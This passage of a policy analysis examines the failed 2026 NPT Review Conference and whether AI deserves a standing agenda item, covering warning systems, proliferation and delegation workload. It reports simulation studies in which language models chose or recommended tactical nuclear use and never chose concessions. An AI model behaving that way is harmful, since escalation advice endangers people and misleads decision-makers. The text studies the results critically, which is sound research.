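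They had little chance to restore the AI language. NPT News in Review's *A Distinct Lack of Urgency as the World Burns* (2026) reported that at a short plenary on Thursday morning, Viet asked the parties to stop trying to improve individual paragraphs and decide whether they could accept the document as a whole. He remained available for private consultations. CRP.4 appeared at midnight with further deletions and no AI language restored.

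### Why the conference failed

Paragraph 15 of CRP.4 contained the sentence that caused the most trouble on the last day: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Viet had put only that paragraph in brackets, the usual sign that delegates have not agreed on a text.

The dispute behind it had continued through all five drafts. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. In the zero draft, Viet tried to reflect both sides' complaints. One paragraph expressed concern about the IAEA Board of Governors' finding that Iran had not complied with its safeguards obligations. The next noted the grave concerns that states had expressed about the attacks on Iranian facilities. Iran objected to the criticism of its conduct, and the United States to the paragraph on the attacks.

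In Rev. 1, Viet dropped both the Board's finding and the reference to attacks on Iran. That satisfied neither government. Iran wanted the attacks back in the text and still refused any mention of concerns about its nuclear programme. In Rev. 3, Viet replaced a call for a diplomatic solution with a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy thought this was tougher in tone than the earlier drafts, but milder than the condemnation some Western and Gulf delegations wanted.

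Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that on the last day the American delegation had insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept that language and complained that the text no longer mentioned the attacks. Consultations continued through Friday 22 May but had produced no solution when the plenary resumed at about 5 p.m.

Viet could have put the draft to the conference anyway, which would have forced either the United States or Iran, depending on the wording, to object in public. According to Rauf, he withheld it, reportedly at China's suggestion. When reporters asked whether Iran or anyone else had blocked agreement, Viet answered, "No one blocked consensus because I understood that there was no consensus" (Sethi and Samudra 2026). His answer was accurate about the procedure, since no delegation had to vote or object. The American representative nevertheless blamed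 Iran in his closing remarks, while Iran's representative condemned the attacks on his country.

Viet called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure, but said there had been difficulties with more than one section. Accounts differ mainly over how much weight to give those other difficulties. Sethi and Samudra trace the failure to divisions that had been worsening for decades and hold the parties collectively responsible. Rauf regards Iran as the immediate cause and the nuclear-weapon states' resistance to disarmament as the deeper one. NPT News in Review's *Let Us Not Await the Ashes* (2026) likewise puts the disagreement over paragraph 15 at the centre of the final day's events.

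The draft had also lost much of its support because of other deletions. In CRP.4, Viet removed the paragraphs on North Korea's nuclear programme and on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine, apparently because Russia objected. This displeased European states, Japan and South Korea. Many non-nuclear-weapon states were disappointed by the text's weak disarmament commitments for the five nuclear-weapon states. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to the draft among governments that normally support the treaty, so it is far from certain that settling the sentence on Iran would have been enough for the draft to be adopted.

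None of these accounts lists AI among the reasons for the collapse. The phrase on emerging technologies was not in brackets, which is good evidence that AI was not one of them. The American representative said his delegation had been ready to join a consensus on the final text, and the Russian representative regretted that Viet had not tabled it, so both governments could accept what the draft still said about emerging technologies. The loss of the stronger language may have added to the general disappointment, but the complaints observers recorded at the end were mostly about disarmament, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine.

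Even if the United States and Iran had settled their dispute on that Friday and no other party had objected, the conference would have adopted a document that did not mention AI or human control. Those who want such language will have to start again in Vienna in 2028, at the first preparatory session of the next cycle. They can quote Rev. 2 there, as the Stockholm Initiative quoted the failed draft of 2022, but their opponents can reply that the President removed the paragraph before the conference ended.

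## Why might AI belong on the treaty's agenda?

In 2000 the parties agreed to consider developments that affect the treaty's operation and purpose, which gives AI a claim to a place on the agenda. That claim would be weak if the agenda covered only conduct that the treaty regulates, because the treaty has no rule on how a nuclear-weapon state should run its warning systems or what software it may use in them. Using AI in warning and decision support could raise the risk of nuclear war, and using it to find hidden missiles and submarines could push governments to build more weapons. Both possibilities bear on Article VI, which covers disarmament. AI could also help a government learn how to make a bomb, which bears on Articles I and II.

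### Early warning and the risk of nuclear use

Nuclear-armed states watch for attacks with satellites and radars, and software already processes much of the data. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might extend this automation by detecting attacks sooner, improving targeting and recommending responses to leaders. The paper, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns of false alarms and missed attacks. Fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could lead a government to automate more. The paper also reports a common worry that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems on.

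False alarms happened long before modern AI. In 1983 Oko, a partly automated Soviet warning system, reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. In November 1979 a training tape loaded into an operational American warning computer set off a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data that an attack would produce. Only someone who looked beyond the sensor data could recognise the mistake.

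People are less likely to look for more information if they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a computer's conclusions, and Su and colleagues fear that operators could come to mistake a program's suggestions for their own judgement. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human still makes the decision, but has only the information the software supplies. The wording that the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024 would allow this arrangement, since it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

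The legal link is weak because Article VI only requires negotiations. A government could run a dangerously unreliable warning system without breaching it. Supporters of an AI item can cite the preamble, in which the parties recognised the need to "make every effort to avert the danger of" nuclear war, but a preamble can only help to interpret obligations, not create them. The parties' practice is more useful to supporters. In 2026 they assigned both Article VI and measures to avert nuclear war to Subsidiary Body 1, so they already discuss the risk of nuclear use as part of disarmament.

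### Why most alarms would be false

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because real attacks are so rare.

Suppose a warning system assesses 10,000 events a year, such as satellite launches, missile tests, odd reflections and sensor faults. It mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack and catches 99% of real attacks. In a century with one real attack, it would assess a million events and raise about 1,000 false alarms and, almost certainly, one true alarm. The chance that any given alarm signals a real attack would therefore be only about one in 1,000, even though the system classifies 99.9% of harmless events correctly.

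A duty officer might then decide which alarms to pass to the national leader. An officer with independent evidence, such as a separate radar that the software does not use, might stop 99% of the false alarms and pass on 95% of the true ones. About ten false alarms would then reach the leader in a century. An officer who sees only the software's output cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. If that officer usually defers to the software and passes on 95% of all alarms, about 950 false ones would reach the leader over the same period. Each alarm passed on would still have about a one in 1,000 chance of being real, so the officer would add almost no protection.

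Finally, suppose that better AI cuts the false-alarm rate tenfold, to one harmless event in 10,000.

| Invented example | False alarms raised in a century | False alarms that reach the leader | Chance that an alarm reaching the leader is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, officer with independent evidence | 1,000 | 10 | About 1 in 12 |
| Original system, officer who defers | 1,000 | 950 | About 1 in 1,000 |
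| Improved system, officer with independent evidence | 100 | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| Improved system, officer who defers | 100 | 95 | About 1 in 100 |

The improved system with a deferential officer sends the leader 95 false alarms, while the original system with a well-informed officer sends ten. So a government that bought better software but trusted it too much could end up less safe. These figures also assume that the officer's evidence is independent of the software's. If something like the 1979 training tape fed both the software and the separate radar display, both checks would fail.

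A leader who receives a false alarm can look for more evidence if there is time to wait. At a Washington roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that talking through diplomats and other human channels slows everyone down, and that this delay can calm a crisis. Participants worried that faster AI-supported decisions would remove some of that delay.

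### Could AI make warning safer?

The example also shows how AI could help, since a tenfold cut in false alarms benefits whichever officer is on duty. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the American Joint Staff, describes similar benefits in a background essay for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable. He expects that AI could combine infrared and radar readings with records of earlier missile launches, and quickly add intelligence on how ready an adversary's nuclear forces are. He accepts that AI might cause a false alarm, but thinks the risk is probably modest compared with that of the semi-automated process already in use. He gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot check this informed judgement.

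Su and colleagues also see a possible benefit, because software that detects an attack sooner could give leaders more time to respond. The benefit would last only if governments kept the extra time for deliberation.

AI could also strengthen human control in less dramatic ways. Lin cites the American programme that continuously vets people who work with nuclear weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble or drug misuse. AI could flag cases for human reviewers, and could help confirm the identity of someone entering a restricted site, for instance by how they walk. Lin considers an application less risky if people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts. Predicting when a missile part will fail meets those conditions much better than judging an adversary's intentions.

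The African Group's 2025 statement seemed to favour banning AI from the management of nuclear weapons, and these possible benefits are an argument against such a ban. They are also a reason for delegates to discuss specific uses, since debating "AI in nuclear systems" as a single subject would mean treating spare parts and attack warnings alike.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how large language models, the programs behind chatbots, behave in imaginary nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On each turn, both sides moved at once. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and an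 accident rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The share of games in which a model used tactical weapons ranged from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when losing.

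GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another. But the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models for advice instead of having them play a game. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, which the team turned into 9,514 prompts by changing the country concerned and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Every model recommended using them in under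 2% of its answers.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Recommendations also varied by country, with the models recommending nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate.

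The two rates of nuclear use, 95% of games and under 2% of answers, measure different things. Payne counted a game if either side used a nuclear weapon, and the average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The set-up probably explains much of the remaining difference. Payne's models were trying to win a contest against an opponent, sometimes with a deadline, while the models in the other study each answered a single question.

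A guest commentator in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects that such simulations have little to do with real command systems. No political leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, the commentator argues, or follow its advice against their own judgement. The commentator also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which was for a project on nuclear decisions. (The commentary describes Payne's models as choosing nuclear weapons "95% of the time", which confuses games with decisions.)

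The objection is largely right about launch decisions. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. Their multiple-choice format also left out options such as private signalling and asking for more information. Neither study tested a system that a military uses for nuclear command, so the results cannot be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war.

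The objection is less convincing when AI is used for advice. A staff officer could use a language model to summarise intelligence or draft options well before a leader decides anything. If the model's recommendation can change when the officer asks again, the leader should know that. South Korea's broad 2025 wording on human control would cover this stage. The experiments therefore give delegates a good reason to ask the nuclear-weapon states whether and how they use such tools.

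### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines survive by hiding in the ocean, and some land-based missiles survive by moving around. Lin warns that if AI and better sensors enabled a government to locate a rival's submarines, that government might be more tempted to try to disarm its rival with a first strike.

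The rival would have reason to respond before that happened. It could build more missiles, make them more mobile, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the attacker's warheads land. The first two responses would add to an arms race. Launch on warning would make the false alarms in the worked example much more dangerous, because the leader would have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

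Analysts in rival countries already reason this way. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that argues for a new mobile missile partly because AI and other advances could expose American submarines. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who described Chinese and Russian worries that improved American tracking would threaten mobile launchers. These fears can influence what governments buy even if neither side can find the other's weapons.

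Williams connects this process to Article VI, which refers to the "cessation" of the nuclear arms race. Williams argues that as long as states rely on nuclear weapons, they will want forces that can survive, so technologies that threaten those forces encourage states to improve their arsenals. A state that falls behind in advanced conventional weapons may also come to depend more on nuclear ones, as Williams thinks Russia has done since invading Ukraine.

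Of the three mechanisms, this one has the clearest connection to the treaty's text, but it still has gaps. Article VI does not forbid governments from developing better sensors, and a program for tracking submarines is not a nuclear weapon. AI's contribution is also hard to measure. Su and colleagues attribute the modernisation of arsenals in large part to emerging technologies, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly linked AI to the early-warning systems that make launch on warning possible.

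Lin concludes that an agreement limiting AI in nuclear forces would be impossible to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but he points out that an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it runs, which a government could easily disguise. He recommends that governments restrain their own use of AI in nuclear forces instead. If he is right, discussions under Article VI could produce declarations or exchanges of information about AI, but probably not traditional arms control.

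### Help with making a bomb

A weapons programme needs skilled people as well as fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at a weapon's core. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that language models could replace some of that expertise by guiding less experienced staff through problems that once required specialists. AI companies want models that are good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability carries over to weapons work, even though the companies have no commercial interest in spreading weapons knowledge.

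AI can also help inspectors and intelligence agencies, for example by searching satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret programme. Allison and Herzog describe the contest with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The Relative Advantage Index is P minus D, where P is a secret programme's ability to avoid detection at time t and D is the ability of inspectors and other governments to detect it. P is initially set at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, with the detectors ahead. P is assumed to rise along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, because commercial AI drives it. D is assumed to rise in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If the index becomes positive, a hidden programme is more likely to succeed than to be caught.

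The starting values are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast. Its most useful feature is the difference in pace, which means detectors could have a comfortable lead today and lose it between two steps.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make it much easier to build a bomb. Fissile material is still difficult to obtain, and enriching uranium takes more than advice from a chatbot. Long, in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, adds that AI needs data from nuclear tests to be of much use in weapons design, and that the established nuclear powers have most of that data. He therefore expects little change in which states acquire weapons. He names one possible exception, China, which has tested less than the United States or Russia and could improve its designs quickly if it obtained more data. But China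 already has nuclear weapons, so that would be a matter for Article VI.

Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so such a state would breach it by building a bomb with a language model's help, just as it would by using textbooks and foreign engineers. AI might make such a breach more likely or harder to detect, but the rule already covers it. Article II does not bind terrorist groups, which cannot be parties to the treaty.

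Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons "in any way". If a company in one of these states released a model that gives useful weapons advice, it would be difficult to argue that the state had broken this promise, because the promise binds governments and the company would have released a general-purpose product to everyone. The case would be stronger against a government that knew about a model's weapons advice and did nothing. The parties could reasonably discuss whether carrying out Article I now includes making developers test their models for such advice and block it.

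Nor does Article I's ban on transferring control prevent a government from automating its own command system, since nobody else receives the weapons.

### Which arguments support a formal item?

All three mechanisms already fit under item 16(a) of the 2026 agenda, so showing that AI matters to the treaty is enough to justify discussing it. To justify a separate item, supporters also have to show what delegates cannot do under the existing headings. Williams and Alvira make the fullest published cases for taking up AI in the review process, but most of their arguments support more discussion rather than a separate item.

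Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, whereas an American-led declaration on military AI had the support of just over 40 in November 2023, according to Alvira. Governments that want the widest possible audience therefore have good reason to raise AI at NPT meetings, but every party can already do so without a new agenda item. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and one of the most alarming recent examples of time pressure involved them. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 his country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

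The legal obligations of the five nuclear-weapon states offer a somewhat better argument. Alvira values the NPT as a formal setting where states with and without nuclear weapons can examine together how AI affects their commitments. Because the five have a duty under Article VI, other parties can ask about AI when they review that duty, and the five cannot easily dismiss the question as a purely national matter. A separate agenda item would give other governments a regular occasion to ask, which may be useful if the disarmament debate leaves no time for the question.

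Alvira also argues that the review process reinforces existing norms and helps shape new ones, here for the responsible use of AI. But the parties have to agree on some wording for a norm to emerge, and they were able to negotiate over human control in 2026 without an AI item. Bringing the same wording back at every session might gradually make it familiar enough to accept, but might also draw attention to the lack of agreement.

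Ignoring AI could also weaken the treaty's standing. Williams warns that political stagnation and a failure to adapt to new technology could make the treaty irrelevant. Alvira fears that avoiding AI to protect consensus would leave the parties out of touch with the technologies that affect nuclear risk. Serious discussion, whether in the formal meetings or around them, would answer most of this concern. UNIDIR's *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026) records one event held around the meetings, an online briefing in February 2026 on what AI means for each of the treaty's three pillars, with an IAEA official on the panel. An agenda item would show more visibly that the parties were adapting, but only if delegates had something substantial to discuss under it.

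Continuity is the strongest argument for a standing item. According to Alvira, the Chair's revised recommendations of May 2025 would have had the nuclear-weapon states reaffirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those recommendations failed, so supporters had to make their case again in 2026. A standing item would spare them from having to win a place for the subject each time. Delegates could ask the five nuclear-weapon states the same questions at every session, such as whether their duty officers have evidence that does not come from the warning software, and compare the answers over several years. AI also changes much faster than the treaty's five-year review cycle, so regular meetings would help delegates stay up to date.

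Regular meetings do not guarantee continuity. If the Secretariat kept no summary records of the AI debate, just as it kept none of the cluster meetings in the last cycle, new delegates would have little to build on. A regular report from the nuclear-weapon states might preserve more from one session to the next than an unrecorded debate.

A separate item would also let delegates consider the subject as a whole. The current headings divide AI among the three Main Committees, so a government that hopes AI will improve inspections and fears it could help a secret weapons programme has to raise the two points in different committees. Item 17 is broad enough to cover both, but each committee discusses it separately.

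Finally, many diplomats lack the technical knowledge that AI requires. Alvira recommends regular consultations between diplomats and scientists, and suggests the parties could give the review process a specific mandate to assess scientific and technological developments that may affect the treaty. This mandate is the closest that either Alvira or Williams comes to proposing a permanent place on the agenda. The parties would have to debate those assessments at each session, and a standing item would be a sensible place to do it. But the mandate would cover every relevant technology, including 3D printing and hypersonic missiles, so it is a stronger argument for an item on science and technology than for one on AI alone.

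## Would a standing item overload the agenda and small delegations?

Even a government that wants to discuss AI might oppose a standing item because it lacks the time and staff for one. Williams wrote in 2024 that the treaty's agenda was "already full" and that work on emerging technologies could distract from disarmament and non-proliferation. Williams argued that the parties would have to take up these technologies without "adding pressure – both in terms of capacity and expectations". Alvira repeats the warning and adds that more basic worries about the health of the treaty have left too little time for AI.

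Neither Williams nor Alvira explains the two kinds of pressure in detail. Capacity presumably means meeting hours and the diplomats to attend them. Expectations are harder to measure, but once a subject has its own slot, every government is under some pressure to have a position on it and eventually to agree on a text. Both still favour discussing AI. Their warning applies to any serious discussion of it, but more strongly to a standing item, because the demands would recur at every session.

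### Meeting time at the 2026 conference

The Review Conference had almost no spare time. UNODA's *Revised draft Proposed Programme of Work* (2026), issued three days before the opening, provided for two three-hour meetings a day. The general debate took eight of these meetings, or 24 hours. Between the afternoon of 1 May and the evening of 15 May, every slot had at least one committee or subsidiary body, and three had two in different rooms.

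| Body | Meetings in the draft programme | Meetings held |
|---|---|---|
| Main Committee I | 6 | 7 |
| Main Committee II | 6 | 7 |
| Main Committee III | 6 | 7 |
| Subsidiary Body 1 (disarmament, averting nuclear war) | 2 | 2 |
| Subsidiary Body 2 (regional issues) | 2 | 3 |
| Subsidiary Body 3 (the review process) | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 29 |

The figures for meetings held come from the chairs' reports in the United Nations transcript of 21 May. Main Committee I began on 30 April, a day earlier than scheduled in the draft programme. The general debate may have finished early, since the Netherlands, speaking for 31 states, praised the President that day for enforcing strict time limits. If so, shorter speeches freed some hours, which were immediately used for existing subjects.

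Those 29 meetings had at most 24 half-day slots, so at least five had to share a slot with another meeting, either in parallel or back to back. A delegate working alone would probably have missed some meetings. The rules let the chair of a Main Committee open a meeting when a quarter of the participating states are present, so it can start without that delegate.

A fourth subsidiary body, devoted to AI, would be especially hard on small delegations. Under the rules that King's College London reprints, subsidiary bodies meet in private. The Secretariat writes summary records of plenary and Main Committee meetings but not of subsidiary body meetings, and it makes sound recordings of those only if the Main Committee asks. A delegation that missed the discussion of AI would have to ask others what was said.

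Some small states also have extra duties. The General Committee consists of the President, 34 vice-presidents and five committee chairs, who must all come from different delegations, so 40 delegations have to send someone. Under the draft programme, it would meet at 9 a.m. twice a week. The same 40 delegations have seats on the Drafting Committee, which was due to meet at the same time as the plenary on four mornings of the final week. Flatoff and Kimball call the vice-presidencies "largely ceremonial", but a two-person delegation that accepted one would have needed both people to cover the two meetings on those mornings.

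Delegates also have to read the conference's documents. The list published by UNODA (2026) goes up to working paper 71, dated the day before the conference closed. If the working papers averaged five pages, the length of the Stockholm Initiative's 2025 paper on emerging technologies, they would total about 355 pages, not counting national reports and the five drafts of the outcome document.

Language makes the reading harder for some delegations. Of the 15 papers registered on UNODA's March list, eight were available only in English, two were available only in Arabic, and five were not yet available. The Secretariat eventually issues papers in all six official languages, but French- and Spanish-speaking delegations had less time to prepare than English-speaking ones.

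### A time budget for the preparatory sessions

A standing item would also take time at the preparatory sessions, which have 60 hours of meetings, with two three-hour meetings a day over ten working days. If 100 of the states that spoke in the 2025 general debate also spoke about AI for five minutes each, they would use eight hours and 20 minutes, or nearly three meetings.

That is close to a worst case, because far fewer states have shown an interest in AI so far and the chair could set a tighter limit. The organisers of a three-day meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 asked delegations to keep their general remarks to three minutes, according to UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

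| Speakers on AI | Minutes each | Total time | Share of a 60-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 14% |
| 100 | 3 | 5 hours | 8% |
| 30 | 5 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2.5% |

A single three-hour meeting on AI at each session seems manageable, though it would take 5% of the total meeting time away from other business. Thirty speakers could have five minutes each, with half an hour left for questions.

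### Which subjects would lose time?

The last cycle had 29 meetings on substance. At three hours each, they came to 87 hours, or roughly 14.5 hours for each of the three clusters and three specific blocs. An AI item would take time from these six, and its effect depends on how the parties divide that loss among them.

| Arrangement over three sessions | Hours for AI | Hours left for each existing cluster or bloc |
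|---|---|---|
| No AI item | 0 | 14.5 |
| One AI meeting per session, all six give up time equally | 9 | 13 |
| AI becomes a seventh equal share | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| One AI meeting per session, all taken from the disarmament cluster | 9 | 5.5 for disarmament, 14.5 for the others |

If all six gave up time equally, each would lose half an hour per session, which delegates would hardly notice. But an equal split would be hard to negotiate. The Middle East bloc dates from the deal that made the treaty permanent, and Arab states would probably resist any cut to its time. Many developing countries care most about peaceful uses. The easiest solution would be to treat AI as a disarmament subject and take the time from the disarmament cluster, where most of the concern about AI already comes up. In the table, that takes more than 60% of the cluster's hours.

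Non-nuclear-weapon states would have good reason to object, since they use that cluster to question the nuclear-weapon states about their arsenals. They also have other plans for the time. In 2023 the chair of a working group on the review process recommended two full meetings at the second preparatory session for the nuclear-weapon states' national reports. Flatoff and Kimball note that the final draft of the 2026 outcome document would have set up discussions of those reports at the next Review Conference. The supporters of irreversibility submitted another working paper on 21 May 2026. A discussion of AI would take time from these subjects, although delegates could ask about AI while discussing the national reports.

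Some of the time for AI could come from business outside the clusters. A United Nations timetable for the 2019 preparatory session set aside the second Thursday morning for organising the Review Conference and the Friday morning for the draft report and recommendations. Preparatory sessions have repeatedly failed to agree on recommendations, so a chair might argue that some of those hours would be better spent on AI. Critics could reply that cutting negotiating time would make agreement even less likely.

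Shorter speeches are a more promising source of time. If 100 states cut their general debate statements from eight minutes to five, they would save five hours, more than enough for a meeting on AI. The 2023 working group chair recommended strict limits on those statements to leave more time for substantive discussion. The 31 states wanted the 2026 outcome document to call for strict time management.

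The same 31 states, most of them European, also proposed holding two preparatory sessions before the next conference instead of three, which would have cut the preparatory time from 180 hours to 120. They wanted to get the cycle back on schedule after the pandemic. The parties did not agree to the proposal, but its sponsors thought they could manage with less time. A standing item would be harder to fit in if states revived the proposal.

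### How many people can a small state send?

More than 50 of the treaty's 191 parties stayed away in 2026, whichever count is used. Flatoff and Kimball reported that 130 states took part. According to the United Nations transcript of 22 May, the Credentials Committee, which checks that delegates have the authority to represent their governments, accepted the credentials of 131 states. Six states handed in papers after it met, though some of them may already have been among the 131. A lack of staff probably explains some of the absences, but cost, indifference and politics could explain others.

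Participant lists give an idea of how much delegations differ. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) for that year's preparatory session names one person for Afghanistan, a counsellor from its permanent mission. Algeria sent an ambassador, its atomic energy commissioner and a director from the commission. The United Nations' *Provisional List of Participants* (2022) for that year's Review Conference names at least five people for Albania, a much smaller country than either. But Albania held a seat on the Security Council at the time, which is a reason to keep a larger mission in New York.

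A country's size is therefore a poor guide to the size of its delegation, and three entries from two meetings are not enough to tell how many delegations consist of one or two people. This is the most serious gap in the evidence. There does not seem to be a published count of delegations by size, but anyone could make one from the list of participants in Part III of the 2026 conference's Final Document and compare the smallest delegations with those of the nuclear-weapon states.

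The draft programme scheduled Main Committees I and III at the same time, in separate rooms, on the afternoon of Friday 15 May. A two-person delegation could have covered both, but would have had nobody free to discuss the first revised draft of the outcome document, which had come out two days earlier. If there had also been a meeting on AI that afternoon, one of the two would have had to leave a committee to attend it. Preparatory sessions are easier because they have no Main Committees and delegates take the clusters one after another.

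### Following nuclear weapons and AI at once

Delegates gain little from attending a meeting if they cannot follow the subject. In a two-person mission, one diplomat probably covers nuclear weapons, AI and most other security questions, while the other handles everything else. The security diplomat may know the history of Article VI well and still be unable to judge a nuclear-weapon state's assurance that its warning software is reliable. A high accuracy figure would not establish that reliability, as the example of false alarms showed.

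Questions about inspections can be just as technical. Alvira lists several, such as how the IAEA could protect the confidential data it uses to train a model, and who would be accountable if an AI-assisted inspection went wrong. Alvira concedes that some need specialist expertise and may fall outside the review process. Larger delegations would not necessarily do better. Algeria's atomic energy officials would have helped greatly with reactors and safeguards, but a delegation assembled for nuclear questions may include nobody who works on machine learning.

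The rotation of venues makes it harder for delegations to build up knowledge. The next preparatory sessions will be in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and the Review Conference will be in New York in 2031. A government that relies on its local missions could send a different diplomat to each preparatory session. Many small states have a mission in New York but none in Vienna, so they must either pay for travel to the first session or miss it.

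Those diplomats had many other meetings in 2026. The military AI meeting in Geneva opened 24 days after the Review Conference closed and ran for 18 hours over 13 sessions. Nuclear weapons shared a 90-minute session with biology, chemistry and other technologies. The Review Conference also had side events during its lunch breaks. UNODA's *Indicative calendar of side events organized by States Parties* (2026) lists at least two in the same slot on the first day, one on nuclear energy in the Middle East and one on the safety of Ukraine's nuclear plants.

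UN budget cuts could make this worse, though probably indirectly. The parties pay for NPT meetings, with the five nuclear-weapon states covering 55% of the cost and the other participants 45%, so a cut in the UN's regular budget does not automatically reduce meeting time. But the Secretariat still has to provide interpreters, translators and record-keepers, and if it has fewer of them, documents could arrive later and in fewer languages. The untranslated papers in March 2026 are not evidence of this, because papers always take time to process. There seems to be no public estimate of how the cuts have affected the review process.

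Unpaid contributions may be a more immediate problem. On 21 May, China's representative said that the United States still owed $420,000. The American delegation was seeking a new formula for dividing costs among the nuclear-weapon states, and the parties left the matter for further consultations. An AI meeting within the existing two weeks would add little cost, but the same governments would have to pay for extra days or a separate expert meeting.

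### Ways to reduce the burden

States can speak through groups. The Netherlands made one statement for 31 states, including Iceland, Luxembourg and Malta. Separate five-minute statements would have taken more than two and a half hours. A week earlier, 86 states and the European Union had signed a single working paper on North Korea. On AI, the African Group's 2025 statement gave dozens of governments a position without requiring each to write its own. But someone in the group still has to know enough to draft the statement, and the smallest members may have little influence on its content.

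Technical briefings could help delegations that lack expertise. UNIDIR held a 90-minute online briefing on AI in February 2026. It began at 7:15 a.m. in New York and just after midnight in Fiji, so UNIDIR's recording was useful for those who couldn't attend live. Alvira would go further and have an independent group of technical experts share its research with every government. The 2023 working group chair suggested a simpler step, letting the chairs of preparatory sessions invite experts to open a discussion.

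The European Leadership Network argues that a fuller discussion of emerging technologies could reduce asymmetries among states. This is plausible if delegates from small missions can ask experts questions. They would learn much less from three hours of prepared statements, which would favour governments that already have specialists to write them.

Travel funding could also help. The working group chair recommended "needs-based financial assistance" to help parties attend the preparatory sessions and the Review Conferences. Such funding would probably make the most difference in Vienna and Geneva, but it would not help a foreign ministry that cannot spare its only disarmament official for two weeks.

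The parties could also limit the item itself. They could hold one three-hour meeting in 2028, with no promise of another, and then see how many states spoke, how many sent someone who could follow the discussion, and how much time it took from other subjects.

Finally, a fixed slot might save small states time. A delegation that wanted to hear everything said about AI in 2026 would have had to follow 21 committee meetings and eight subsidiary body meetings. If AI had one meeting, announced months ahead, the delegation could ask its capital for instructions, read two or three papers, and send its only available person for a single morning. Only governments already trying to follow the subject would benefit, but they could save many hours.

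A standing item would save small delegations work only if other delegations raised AI only under that item, and the rules would not require that. States that care about human control would still want it in the disarmament text. Regional issues had both a committee and a subsidiary body in 2026, yet the conflict over Iran took up time elsewhere from the first day, starting with the dispute over its vice-presidency. If AI also came up outside its own item, small delegations would have one more meeting to attend and would still have to follow all the others.

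## Would a standing item deepen the disputes between the parties?

A standing item might also give the parties one more thing to argue about. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Rand (2024) warned that discussing AI in the P5 process, the preparatory sessions and the Review Conference could make existing nuclear disputes harder to settle. She did not discuss a standing item, but the risk would presumably be greater if AI came up at every session.

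### How AI could get caught up in other quarrels

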